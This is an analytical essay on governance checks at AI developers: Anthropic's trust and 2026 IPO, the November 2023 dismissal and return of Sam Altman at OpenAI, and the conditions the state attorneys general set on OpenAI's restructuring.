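Anthropic isn't struggling, which suggests that its check is not a heavy burden. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). On November 19 it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. The stock rose 17% on its first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week, though by December 4 they were about 45% above it.

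The dispute with the Pentagon had no visible effect on these totals. Based on the growth rates in the filing, Anthropic took in about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when Hegseth issued his declaration, and about $11.6 billion in the second. It might have earned more without the dispute, but any loss was small enough for other growth to outweigh it.

The third quarter was less impressive in other ways. Growth over the previous quarter slowed to about 47%, from about 144% the quarter before, and an operating profit turned into an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. (Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes.)

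In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' for a time. He lists several versions of Claude that people disliked, data-retention issues with another, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and mentions claims that demand is seasonal. Neither his explanation nor Anthropic's involves the trust, so any market share the company lost for these reasons was not lost because of the check.

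### A check nobody has used against investors

Anthropic's success doesn't show how much the trust would hurt the business if the directors it elects blocked something investors badly wanted. Fried acknowledged to Gioino that the arrangement is untested. Until a real conflict arises, the trust requires little more from Anthropic than some consultation and money for its expenses.

The share price does not reveal it either. If buyers think there is a 2% chance that the directors will one day block a decision worth a quarter of the company's value, they should pay 0.5% less for the shares. Nobody could detect that discount in a stock that moved 17% in a day, and there is no otherwise identical company without a trust to compare Anthropic with.

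Investors may also have paid full price because they expect the trust to give way. The failsafe limits how much the trust can cost them. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Directors chosen with that in mind might rarely block anything profitable, so they would cost shareholders little but also do little to protect the public.

Unilever's experience with Ben & Jerry's shows that a quiet period can be a poor guide to later costs. After two decades without open conflict, the Ben & Jerry's directors made an announcement on Israel in 2021. Around that time, Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The announcement cannot explain the whole fall, because Unilever also published disappointing financial results at about the same time. Even so, an investor who had estimated the cost of these directors from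 the years 2000 to 2020 would have badly underestimated it.

### Would selection act in time?

A company can survive a costly conflict if it has enough money. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it went public, out of $141 billion raised, according to Mowshowitz. At the third quarter's rate of operating loss, about $2.3 billion a year, the cash on hand would last more than fifty years.

The company's spending commitments make it much less secure than this suggests. It has disclosed about $895 billion of them, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can meet them only by continuing to grow or raising more money. Companies such as Google and Meta have the wide margins that help a company survive under Alchian's test. They can pay for AI out of advertising, and they have no guardians. Anthropic depends on investors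 who are willing to wait for returns, and they can become impatient quickly if growth stops.

Short timelines weaken the claim that the market will eliminate constrained companies before their checks matter. Ortutay reports that in September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. If that is roughly right, some of the decisions that most need a check will come up within a year, and a company with Anthropic's reserves is unlikely to go under that soon.

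But fast progress may also make small delays more damaging. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI systems increasingly improve their own successors ("closing the loop"), and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Its models already write a large and growing share of its code and do a growing share of its research. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months can grow into a much longer one. A two-month pause would then do far more damage than the one-time loss in the growth example.

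This seems to be the most convincing version of the elimination argument for AI, but it applies to some kinds of caution more than others. A company that withholds a finished model from customers loses sales but can still use the model in its own research, if it considers that safe. A company that refuses to train the model, or to let it do research, falls behind in the research loop. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was about release, and a successor was on sale within two months, so the case is little evidence of how much a company loses by stopping development.

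Anthropic's management evidently takes seriously the danger of slowing down when competitors don't. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will accept outside evaluators working inside it, but will slow its frontier work only if the rest of the industry does too. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic used to pause work on models it classed as dangerous, but would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model.

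Such a company gives up some of its caution before the market drives it out of business. Market pressure could similarly lead OpenAI to seek amendments that weaken the checks on it. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, it would be no surprise for the company to ask the state attorneys general to modify the agreement behind its 2025 restructuring.

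### Companies that start without guardians

Market pressure may affect companies that do not exist yet more than those that do. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, were among the safety-minded researchers who left after the crisis of November 2023. Sutskever then founded Safe Superintelligence, and Murati founded Thinking Machines. Gioino reported in June 2026 that neither company had adopted guardians, though either could have changed its structure since.

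When Safe Superintelligence launched in 2024, its founders said its business model would insulate safety from short-term commercial pressures. That relies on patient investors and the founders' judgment, and nobody could overrule them if the investors lost patience or the founders changed their minds.

It is harder to say whether the market influenced these choices. Investors may have refused to fund a company with guardians, or the founders may never have suggested having them. Both founders had seen a board of guardians fail firsthand. Sutskever took part in dismissing Altman and publicly regretted it three days later, while Murati briefly replaced Altman as chief executive. Both signed the letter in which staff threatened to leave. That experience gave them good reason to avoid guardians whatever investors thought, and founders also tend to want control.

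Fried and Reiter have found guardians at only three companies, so it is not surprising that two more start-ups lack them. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI, and they adopted guardians when they set up their trust in 2023, a few months before the crisis at OpenAI. Two founders who left OpenAI after the crisis did not. We would expect this pattern if people learned from the crisis, but three companies are far too few to establish that they did.

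These choices are also evidence about whether a check helps a company attract staff. Sutskever and Murati were competing for safety-minded researchers, so they would have had an obvious reason to offer guardians if those researchers strongly preferred companies that had them. Perhaps researchers care more about who leads a company than about who can overrule its leader. Staff still leave companies without guardians, however. In an article that Fried and Reiter cite, Fortune described a wave of defections in January 2026 from Thinking Machines, then valued at $12 billion.

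OpenAI and Anthropic may matter more as examples than as competitors, if Alchian was right that people facing uncertainty copy what has visibly worked. Founders now have a well-known failure to avoid in OpenAI's crisis and a success to copy in Anthropic's listing, although Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has yet to face a serious conflict. Fried told Gioino that somebody might use a structure like Anthropic's again if it works for 10 or 15 years, but "otherwise I don't see it."

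## How OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

The crisis that may have put later founders off mission guardians began on Friday, November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Late the following Tuesday, the board agreed to take him back. The directors still had the legal power to dismiss him, but they gave in after nearly all of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft.

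### From the dismissal to the return

On that Friday morning the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had six directors. Altman was one, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, was chairman. The other four decided to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were independent directors and held no equity in OpenAI.

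On a video call at noon, the directors told Altman he was fired. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The directors gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, expecting him to stay on as an executive, but he resigned in protest. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

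Microsoft owned 49% of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary but had only a few minutes' warning of Altman's firing. It publicly stood by its partnership with OpenAI under Murati, but Fried and Reiter report that it privately pressed hard for Altman's return, as did Thrive Capital and other investors. OpenAI's senior managers also argued with the directors. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that the "destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission".

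The board got little support from the people it chose to replace Altman. Murati led the effort to bring him back, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the livestreaming site Twitch, and told staff in a memo that firing Altman was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing. The directors also met with Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

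Microsoft responded to Shear's appointment by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and it assured the rest of OpenAI's staff that it had jobs for them. Salesforce was also trying to recruit them, as Jones reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (2023).

On Monday OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", the Sun Journal reported. About 500 people had signed at first, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati and Sutskever both signed, leaving three directors holding out.

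The directors held out for one more day before reaching a deal late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, a position it later gave up because of antitrust concerns. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024. In a message to staff published in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, he wrote, "We didn't lose a single employee," although he also welcomed back three researchers who had rejoined.

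### What the staff stood to lose

When the board acted, OpenAI's employees were probably weeks away from being able to sell some of their shares. Thrive Capital was leading a group of investors that planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, or possibly more, from employees and other shareholders. The price valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, nearly three times its $29 billion valuation earlier that year. If employees had sold the whole $1 billion, the 770 of them would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. The real amounts must have varied widely, and other shareholders could sell too.

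Altman's dismissal put the planned sale of employee shares in jeopardy, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that outside investors were pulling out of such deals and considering writing down the value of OpenAI's equity to zero. The sale resumed as soon as Altman returned, Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. It closed in February 2024 at the original $86 billion valuation, according to Gulf News. Employees who wanted to sell therefore had a clear financial reason to sign the letter, whatever they thought of Altman.

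### The outside review and the trial

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. Its lawyers went through more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings. They found that the previous directors had dismissed Altman because trust between them and him had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. They had acted in a hurry and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that they were within their rights to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it.

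OpenAI never published the full report. The committee's members, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back and had good reason to want the matter closed. Still, some findings are awkward for Altman. WilmerHale judged that the board's statement about his lack of candor accurately described its reasons for firing him, and Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

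More detail emerged in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI, a company he co-founded, of betraying its charitable mission. Toner testified that the directors had reacted to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). McCauley described repeated crises and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

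Sutskever had been considering action against Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he had compiled a 52-page document on what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". He testified that he later signed the staff letter to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati said Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denied being dishonest.

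These witnesses were not neutral. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and Sutskever and Murati now run companies that could compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever also holds a stake in OpenAI that he put at about $7 billion, so he had a strong financial reason not to damage its chief executive. His account also agrees with what the board announced in 2023, long before there was a lawsuit.

### Why legal power was not enough

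Altman has said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure of its own kind. According to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*, he clarified in court that the old board had formally fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors. The new directors inherited the same legal power to fire a chief executive.

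A small decision model helps explain why that power was worth so little. (The model is this reference's own, and all the values in it are invented.) For a board that cares only about its mission, dismissing the chief executive makes sense only if

> value of what remains under the board − harm done by those who leave > value of keeping the chief executive

All three values measure benefit to the mission, not money. Suppose OpenAI is worth 100 with its whole staff and a trustworthy chief executive, and 60 under a chief executive whom the board cannot trust. Suppose also that people who leave do harm equal to 30% of the value they take with them, because they continue the same work where the board cannot stop it.

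| Share of value the board retains | What remains | Harm by leavers | Result of dismissal | Keeping the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 3 | 87 | 60 |
| 10% | 10 | 27 | −17 | 60 |

The board should dismiss the chief executive if retention is 90% but not if it is 10%, even though its legal authority, motives and evidence are the same in both cases. The break-even point is about 69%.

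Nobody knows the retention rate in advance. If the directors think either 90% or 10% will stay, they should go ahead only if they put the chance of 10% below about 26%. WilmerHale found that OpenAI's directors did not foresee the turmoil, which suggests they thought this chance was small.

The model also helps assess the director's remark about destroying the company. If OpenAI under Altman was a danger to humanity, closing it might have served the mission, provided its researchers scattered or stopped. But Microsoft had offered to hire them together, under Altman, at a company where no nonprofit could overrule them. The work would have continued without the board's influence. A director who thought Altman's leadership was dangerous at OpenAI should have expected it to be about as dangerous at Microsoft.

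By Monday night, all but 23 employees had signed the letter. If the directors believed it, they could have rehired Altman out of concern for the mission alone, which is roughly why Sutskever said he signed. So giving in is not evidence that they had stopped caring about the mission. However, the model leaves out precedent. Once a board has backed down, the next chief executive knows that a staff revolt can work, and a board that considered this would have held out longer.

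### Was the power already gone, or did the board waste it?

Perhaps no dismissal of Altman could have lasted, however well the board handled it. If so, the staff's threat to leave amounted to a bypass, and the board had lost its power over the chief executive before it voted. The order of events supports this reading. The directors withstood three days of argument and pressure from investors, then gave in a day after nearly all the staff had signed the letter threatening to leave. Microsoft also had power over OpenAI that did not depend on the staff. Earlier in 2023, Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

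Formally, though, the directors approved the reversal themselves, and they kept some bargaining power to the end. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman did not immediately get theirs back, and the new board promised an independent review. A board with no power would probably have got less. But the directors' only other option was to run a company with almost no employees, so in substance this was very close to a bypass of the board.

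Or the board may have had enough power and used it badly. WilmerHale's findings about the rushed process support this reading, as does the conduct of the two interim chief executives, Murati and Shear. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". She shared some of his concerns, yet within days she was working to bring Altman back, which suggests the directors had not secured her support. Shear wanted evidence, and although the board had a 52-page document, it apparently did not satisfy him. Sutskever avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first that Microsoft had offered to take in the staff.

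*Amoral Drift* speculates about a reason for such errors: the nonprofit's directors had no shareholders to answer to and were far removed from the employees' daily work, so they may not have realized how the staff and Microsoft would react. This fits WilmerHale's finding that the turmoil took them by surprise. If it is right, the board's independence from investors also cut it off from information it needed to use its power.

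But the directors acted in secret because, with more warning, Altman could have organized his supporters before the vote instead of after it. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

It is hard to say how many employees a better explanation would have won over. In the invented example, if every employee were equally valuable, the board would have had to keep about 510 of the 747 who signed. That seems like a lot for any explanation to achieve, but the 747 were reacting to an unexplained dismissal by a board that seemed to be losing, and many might never have signed if the first 500 had not.

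There is more direct evidence that the board made mistakes than that it was powerless, because witnesses can describe what the directors did but not how the staff would have reacted if the directors had acted differently. Both explanations could be true. The dismissal was very hard to sustain because the staff had guaranteed jobs elsewhere, and the directors then did almost nothing to improve their chances. But the remedy depends on the explanation, since better preparation might have been enough if the board's mistakes were the only problem, but would not have helped much if the staff would have left anyway.

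### Double trouble

Fried and Reiter think the guardians went too far. They call it "double trouble" when guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of their own mission, and they count both OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's as examples. OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out the investors, yet Altman stayed in charge, while most of the guardians and the most safety-minded researchers left. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors appointed by investors would have caused such a crisis.

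Most of the evidence that investors were harmed shows only that they were in danger. Microsoft's share price fell when the news broke, and the employees' share sale was delayed. But the sale closed at the planned price, Altman reported that OpenAI had not lost any customers, and by May 2026 the company was valued at $852 billion, about ten times its valuation in the share sale. Investors faced a frightening risk they had not chosen, and most then did extremely well. The departures of Sutskever and Murati may have reduced their gains, but nobody can estimate by how much.

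There is better evidence that the dismissal set back the mission. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded her team, which studied how to prepare for highly capable AI, and another that worked on keeping such AI under human control. Members could look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, and she left.

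Even so, the dismissal may not have caused these changes. Campbell had watched OpenAI shift from research toward commercial products throughout her time there, and that shift might have led the company to close the teams even if the board had never acted. Whether the directors made things worse depends on how much they would have achieved by leaving Altman in place. If he was resisting their oversight, as they testified, that may have been very little.

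Fried and Reiter's argument is therefore more convincing as a warning to investors than as a reason for guardians to do less. A board that is too afraid of a crisis to ever dismiss a chief executive it distrusts gives up the same power that OpenAI's board lost when it dismissed Sam Altman.

### Candor or safety?

The directors may not have been trying to stop anything unsafe. Their 2023 statement was about candor, WilmerHale ruled out product safety as the cause, and Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati all described dishonesty or manipulation. News reports from the time offer some evidence of a dispute over safety. Fried and Reiter cite accounts that the directors thought Altman was commercializing products too hastily, and that he had clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. But they concede that the directors may have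 had other reasons, or may simply have disliked him.

The evidence clearly favors doubts about Altman's candor as the immediate cause of his firing, but candor and safety are hard to separate here, because directors who supervise safety through a chief executive's reports cannot do it if they don't believe the reports. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors doubted their oversight was working just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. The directors had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Sutskever considered Altman's conduct unhelpful to any grand goal, including safe AI.

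David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, made a similar point. The lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He had no evidence of his own that the allegation was true.

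If the board's concern was the chief executive's candor, the staff revolt shows that it could not remove a leader it distrusted. The revolt is weaker evidence about whether the board could have stopped a dangerous model. Employees who had seen test results showing danger might have sided with the board, or at least not threatened to leave within three days. They would also have had less to lose from halting one release than from the removal of the person they believed had made the company successful.

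### Could staff defend a check?

*Amoral Drift* attributes much of the staff's power, and how they used it, to the way OpenAI paid them. Start-ups rarely have enough cash to pay what scarce researchers can demand, and banks are reluctant to lend it, so start-ups pay partly in equity. Employees who earn only a salary usually prefer a stable employer to a risky strategy, because they could lose their jobs if the strategy failed and other people would get most of the gains if it succeeded. Equity gives employees a share of those gains, and AI developers who lose their jobs can quickly find others. They therefore come to want what investors want, which makes them "superstakeholders" in the chapter's sense.

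The pending share sale fits this account well, but it does not prove that money drove the revolt. Employees also had reason to be angry about an unexplained dismissal, many of them evidently admired Altman, and few people want to be among the last 23 who haven't signed. Equity could even have held them back, because anyone who moved to Microsoft would have left behind shares in a company they had helped to empty. Employees could therefore threaten to leave easily, but might have lost a lot of money by doing it. The board might have treated the threat as a bluff. With the invented numbers, this would have been a mistake even if half of the company's value had stayed, since the dismissal would have yielded only 35, against 60 for rehiring Altman.

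Employees could also use the same threat to leave to defend a check on the chief executive. If most of OpenAI's staff had refused to work for anyone who defied the board, Altman would have been left with almost no staff, and Microsoft would have had few people to hire.

Employees are less likely to threaten to quit to defend a check on the company than they were to bring Altman back. In 2023, their loyalty to him and their financial interest both favored his return, but employees who defend a check against a profitable decision have to act against the value of their own shares. They also need a reason to act together on a particular day. Altman's firing gave them one, but they would have no such occasion if the board gradually stopped receiving important documents. Their threat also has to be large. If the 70 employees who cared most about safety threatened to leave, OpenAI would still have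 91% of its staff without them, and managers would probably let them go unless they were unusually hard to replace.

The people who care most about a check may also leave one at a time, as Campbell did, so fewer of them remain to defend it in the next dispute. Anthropic's seven founders eventually gave the industry a second company with guardians, but their departure from OpenAI did nothing to strengthen its board.

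*Amoral Drift* proposes changing the incentive by giving employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Such awards usually run for three years, which may be too short to cover some of the dangers, and somebody has to judge whether the company met the goals. The chapter suggests an outside body like Anthropic's trust rather than the board, which might itself drift from its mission. That body could then reduce the pay of employees who pushed for something reckless, leverage that OpenAI's directors did not have in 2023.

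## OpenAI's restructuring and the power of state attorneys general

After the 2023 crisis, OpenAI's board had new members but the same legal powers. A year later, the company proposed to take most of those powers away from the nonprofit. First it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI had incorporated, and California, where it operated. Both are their states' elected chief legal officers, and part of their job is to supervise charities.

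### The capped-profit company

When OpenAI's nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped investors' returns. The economist Luigi Zingales, quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, puts the cap at 100 times the capital invested. Under that cap, an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and everything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Greg Brockman wrote at the time that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value it created would go back to the world.

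The nonprofit had authority over everything the company did. The subsidiary was a limited liability company, and its governing contract, the operating agreement, put the mission above all else. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, reminded the attorneys general of this in May 2025. OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI.

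In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional company with no cap on profits, according to The Fletcher School. OpenAI later told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed out of recent rounds because of the nonprofit's role. Zingales doubted that the structure held back fundraising and suspected that the real aim of restructuring was to escape the duty to benefit humanity. OpenAI had a motive to exaggerate investors' objections, but the debt condition shows that at least some investors cared enough to put their demand in writing.

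### The plan to end nonprofit control

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI proposed creating a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control" its business. The nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. It would own shares, reportedly worth about $30 billion, but would have no more control than any other minority shareholder. Investors would get ordinary shares in a company that no outside body could overrule.

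The attorneys general would also have lost most of their influence, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out. They supervise charities, so they have authority over OpenAI's business only through the nonprofit. If the new company had ignored its mission, only shareholders could have sued.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's proposed restructuring on October 9, 2024, when news of it first came out. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

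On May 5, 2025, OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and with the two attorneys general. The critics' public letters and Elon Musk's lawsuit probably added pressure, so the attorneys general may not deserve all the credit. But unlike Musk, they could block the deal on the public's behalf without first having to prove that they had a right to sue.

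The revised plan still gave investors what they most wanted by removing the profit cap. The nonprofit's "control" could also mean very little, because directors of a PBC normally balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The critics warned that a nonprofit could appoint every director and still lose the old rule that the mission came first.

### What OpenAI agreed to in October 2025

In October 2025, the two attorneys general agreed not to object to a final version after OpenAI accepted about 20 conditions. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three structures.

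| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's authority | Whole company | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors; approves safety decisions and some structural changes |
| Mission comes before profit | Always | No | On safety and security only |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a possible later award of shares |
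| State oversight of the business | Through the nonprofit | None | Through the nonprofit, and under written conditions |

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of stock called Class N. Under the memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI, this stock gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation can also remove directors. Other shareholders can remove them too, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

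At present this exception matters little. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares have to support it. That is impossible without Microsoft, which owns 27%. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. But new share issues will dilute the Foundation's stake, and if it fell to 10%, 74% of the other shares would be enough for a removal.

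The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or weaken the Class N stock. It also needs approval to issue most new shares that could vote on directors.

On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board must, in effect, approve the company's actions in this area. It can halt a model's release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk tests. Its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.

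The reach of these rules depends on what counts as "safety and security", which OpenAI has not publicly defined. The committee's authority comes partly from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has never published. A decision to release a model with dangerous hacking skills is obviously covered, but a military contract is a less clear case. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering matters such as lobbying.

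Microsoft gained uncapped shares worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now extend to AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that in return, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware. SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its planned investment.

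### What the profit cap was worth

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. At that valuation, its earlier stake of about 2% would have been worth $10 billion.

But the caps mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable. Let *C* be the most that all investors together could have taken under the caps, and *V* the total value OpenAI eventually creates for its owners. Once *V* exceeded *C*, the old rules would have given the nonprofit *V* − *C*. The new rules give it 0.26*V*. The nonprofit is therefore worse off if

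> *V* > *C* ÷ 0.74

This leaves out the old 2% stake, later dilution and any additional shares. OpenAI has not published the details of the caps, so outsiders don't know *C*. If *C* were $2 trillion, the change would leave the nonprofit worse off once OpenAI was worth more than about $2.7 trillion.

Obsolete uses the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth to reach a much larger figure for OpenAI, $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would have kept less than 1% of that under the caps, or under $309 billion. With a 27% stake and no dilution, it would have about $8.3 trillion. Most of the difference would have gone to the nonprofit, which is why Zvi Mowshowitz called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history.

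Sam Altman defended removing the cap by saying that it made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". If he is right, OpenAI would probably never have reached the cap, and removing it cost the public little. Obsolete asks why investors would then have fought to remove it. They may have thought enormous profits had become plausible, though some may just have wanted ordinary shares, which are easier to value and sell.

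The cap never let anyone stop a decision, so lifting it was not hollowing in itself, but it did change what people stand to gain from a decision. An investor with uncapped shares loses more when a safety committee delays a very profitable model. The Foundation has a similar incentive because it also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, that pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the Foundation toward speed when the public would be better off with caution.

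### Who can enforce the conditions

The public has no direct way to make a PBC serve its mission, but under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Jennings can take the Foundation's directors to court if they neglect their duty to the mission, for instance by allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Bonta has similar authority over charitable assets in California, and a San Francisco court hears disputes under his agreement with OpenAI.

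That agreement also requires OpenAI's senior managers to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a sale of the company, a change of mission, a reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

The agreement entitles Bonta to notice of these changes but gives him no veto, so he would have to persuade a judge to stop one. The Foundation also keeps its powers over directors and structural changes only while it holds its Class N stock, and its own board decides whether to give that stock up. Still, OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent, and a Foundation board that gave up control and got nothing in return would risk a lawsuit.

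The attorneys general also face the threat that a company will leave their state. According to Obsolete, OpenAI executives told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it could not restructure. Altman said he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. But the concessions Bonta announced in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) included a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state. An elected official who cares about local jobs and taxes may hesitate to push a company too hard if it might leave.

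### Was this hollowing?

OpenAI's restructuring hollowed out the nonprofit's control by amending the rules set in 2019. The nonprofit could once stop any decision the company made, but now it can stop only those about safety, security and its own rights. For other decisions, it must rely on the directors it appoints. Not For Private Gain says the result is much better than the December 2024 plan but still calls it "a significant downgrade" from the earlier structure.

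The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings, which critics often cite, is weak evidence because the legally important mission is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the recapitalization left unchanged. The company's directors also have to follow the charter's safety rule whatever the tax filing contains. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the statement in nine filings. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, showed that the version for 2024 is one sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and doesn't mention safety. Fried, who is no admirer of the structure, told Gioino that dropping "safely" was not very consequential.

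The shared directors are a better reason for doubt. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had promised that a second director, in addition to Kolter, would serve only the Foundation, and it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

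OpenAI may also have made its chief executive harder to dismiss. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) describes an analysis by David Schizer, the expert Musk's lawyers hired. By this account, dismissal now requires the votes of two thirds of the non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. The new rule would protect a chief executive who has the support of just over a third of the non-employee directors, unless the Foundation replaced some of them first. It would not have saved Altman in 2023, because all three non-employee directors voted to dismiss him.

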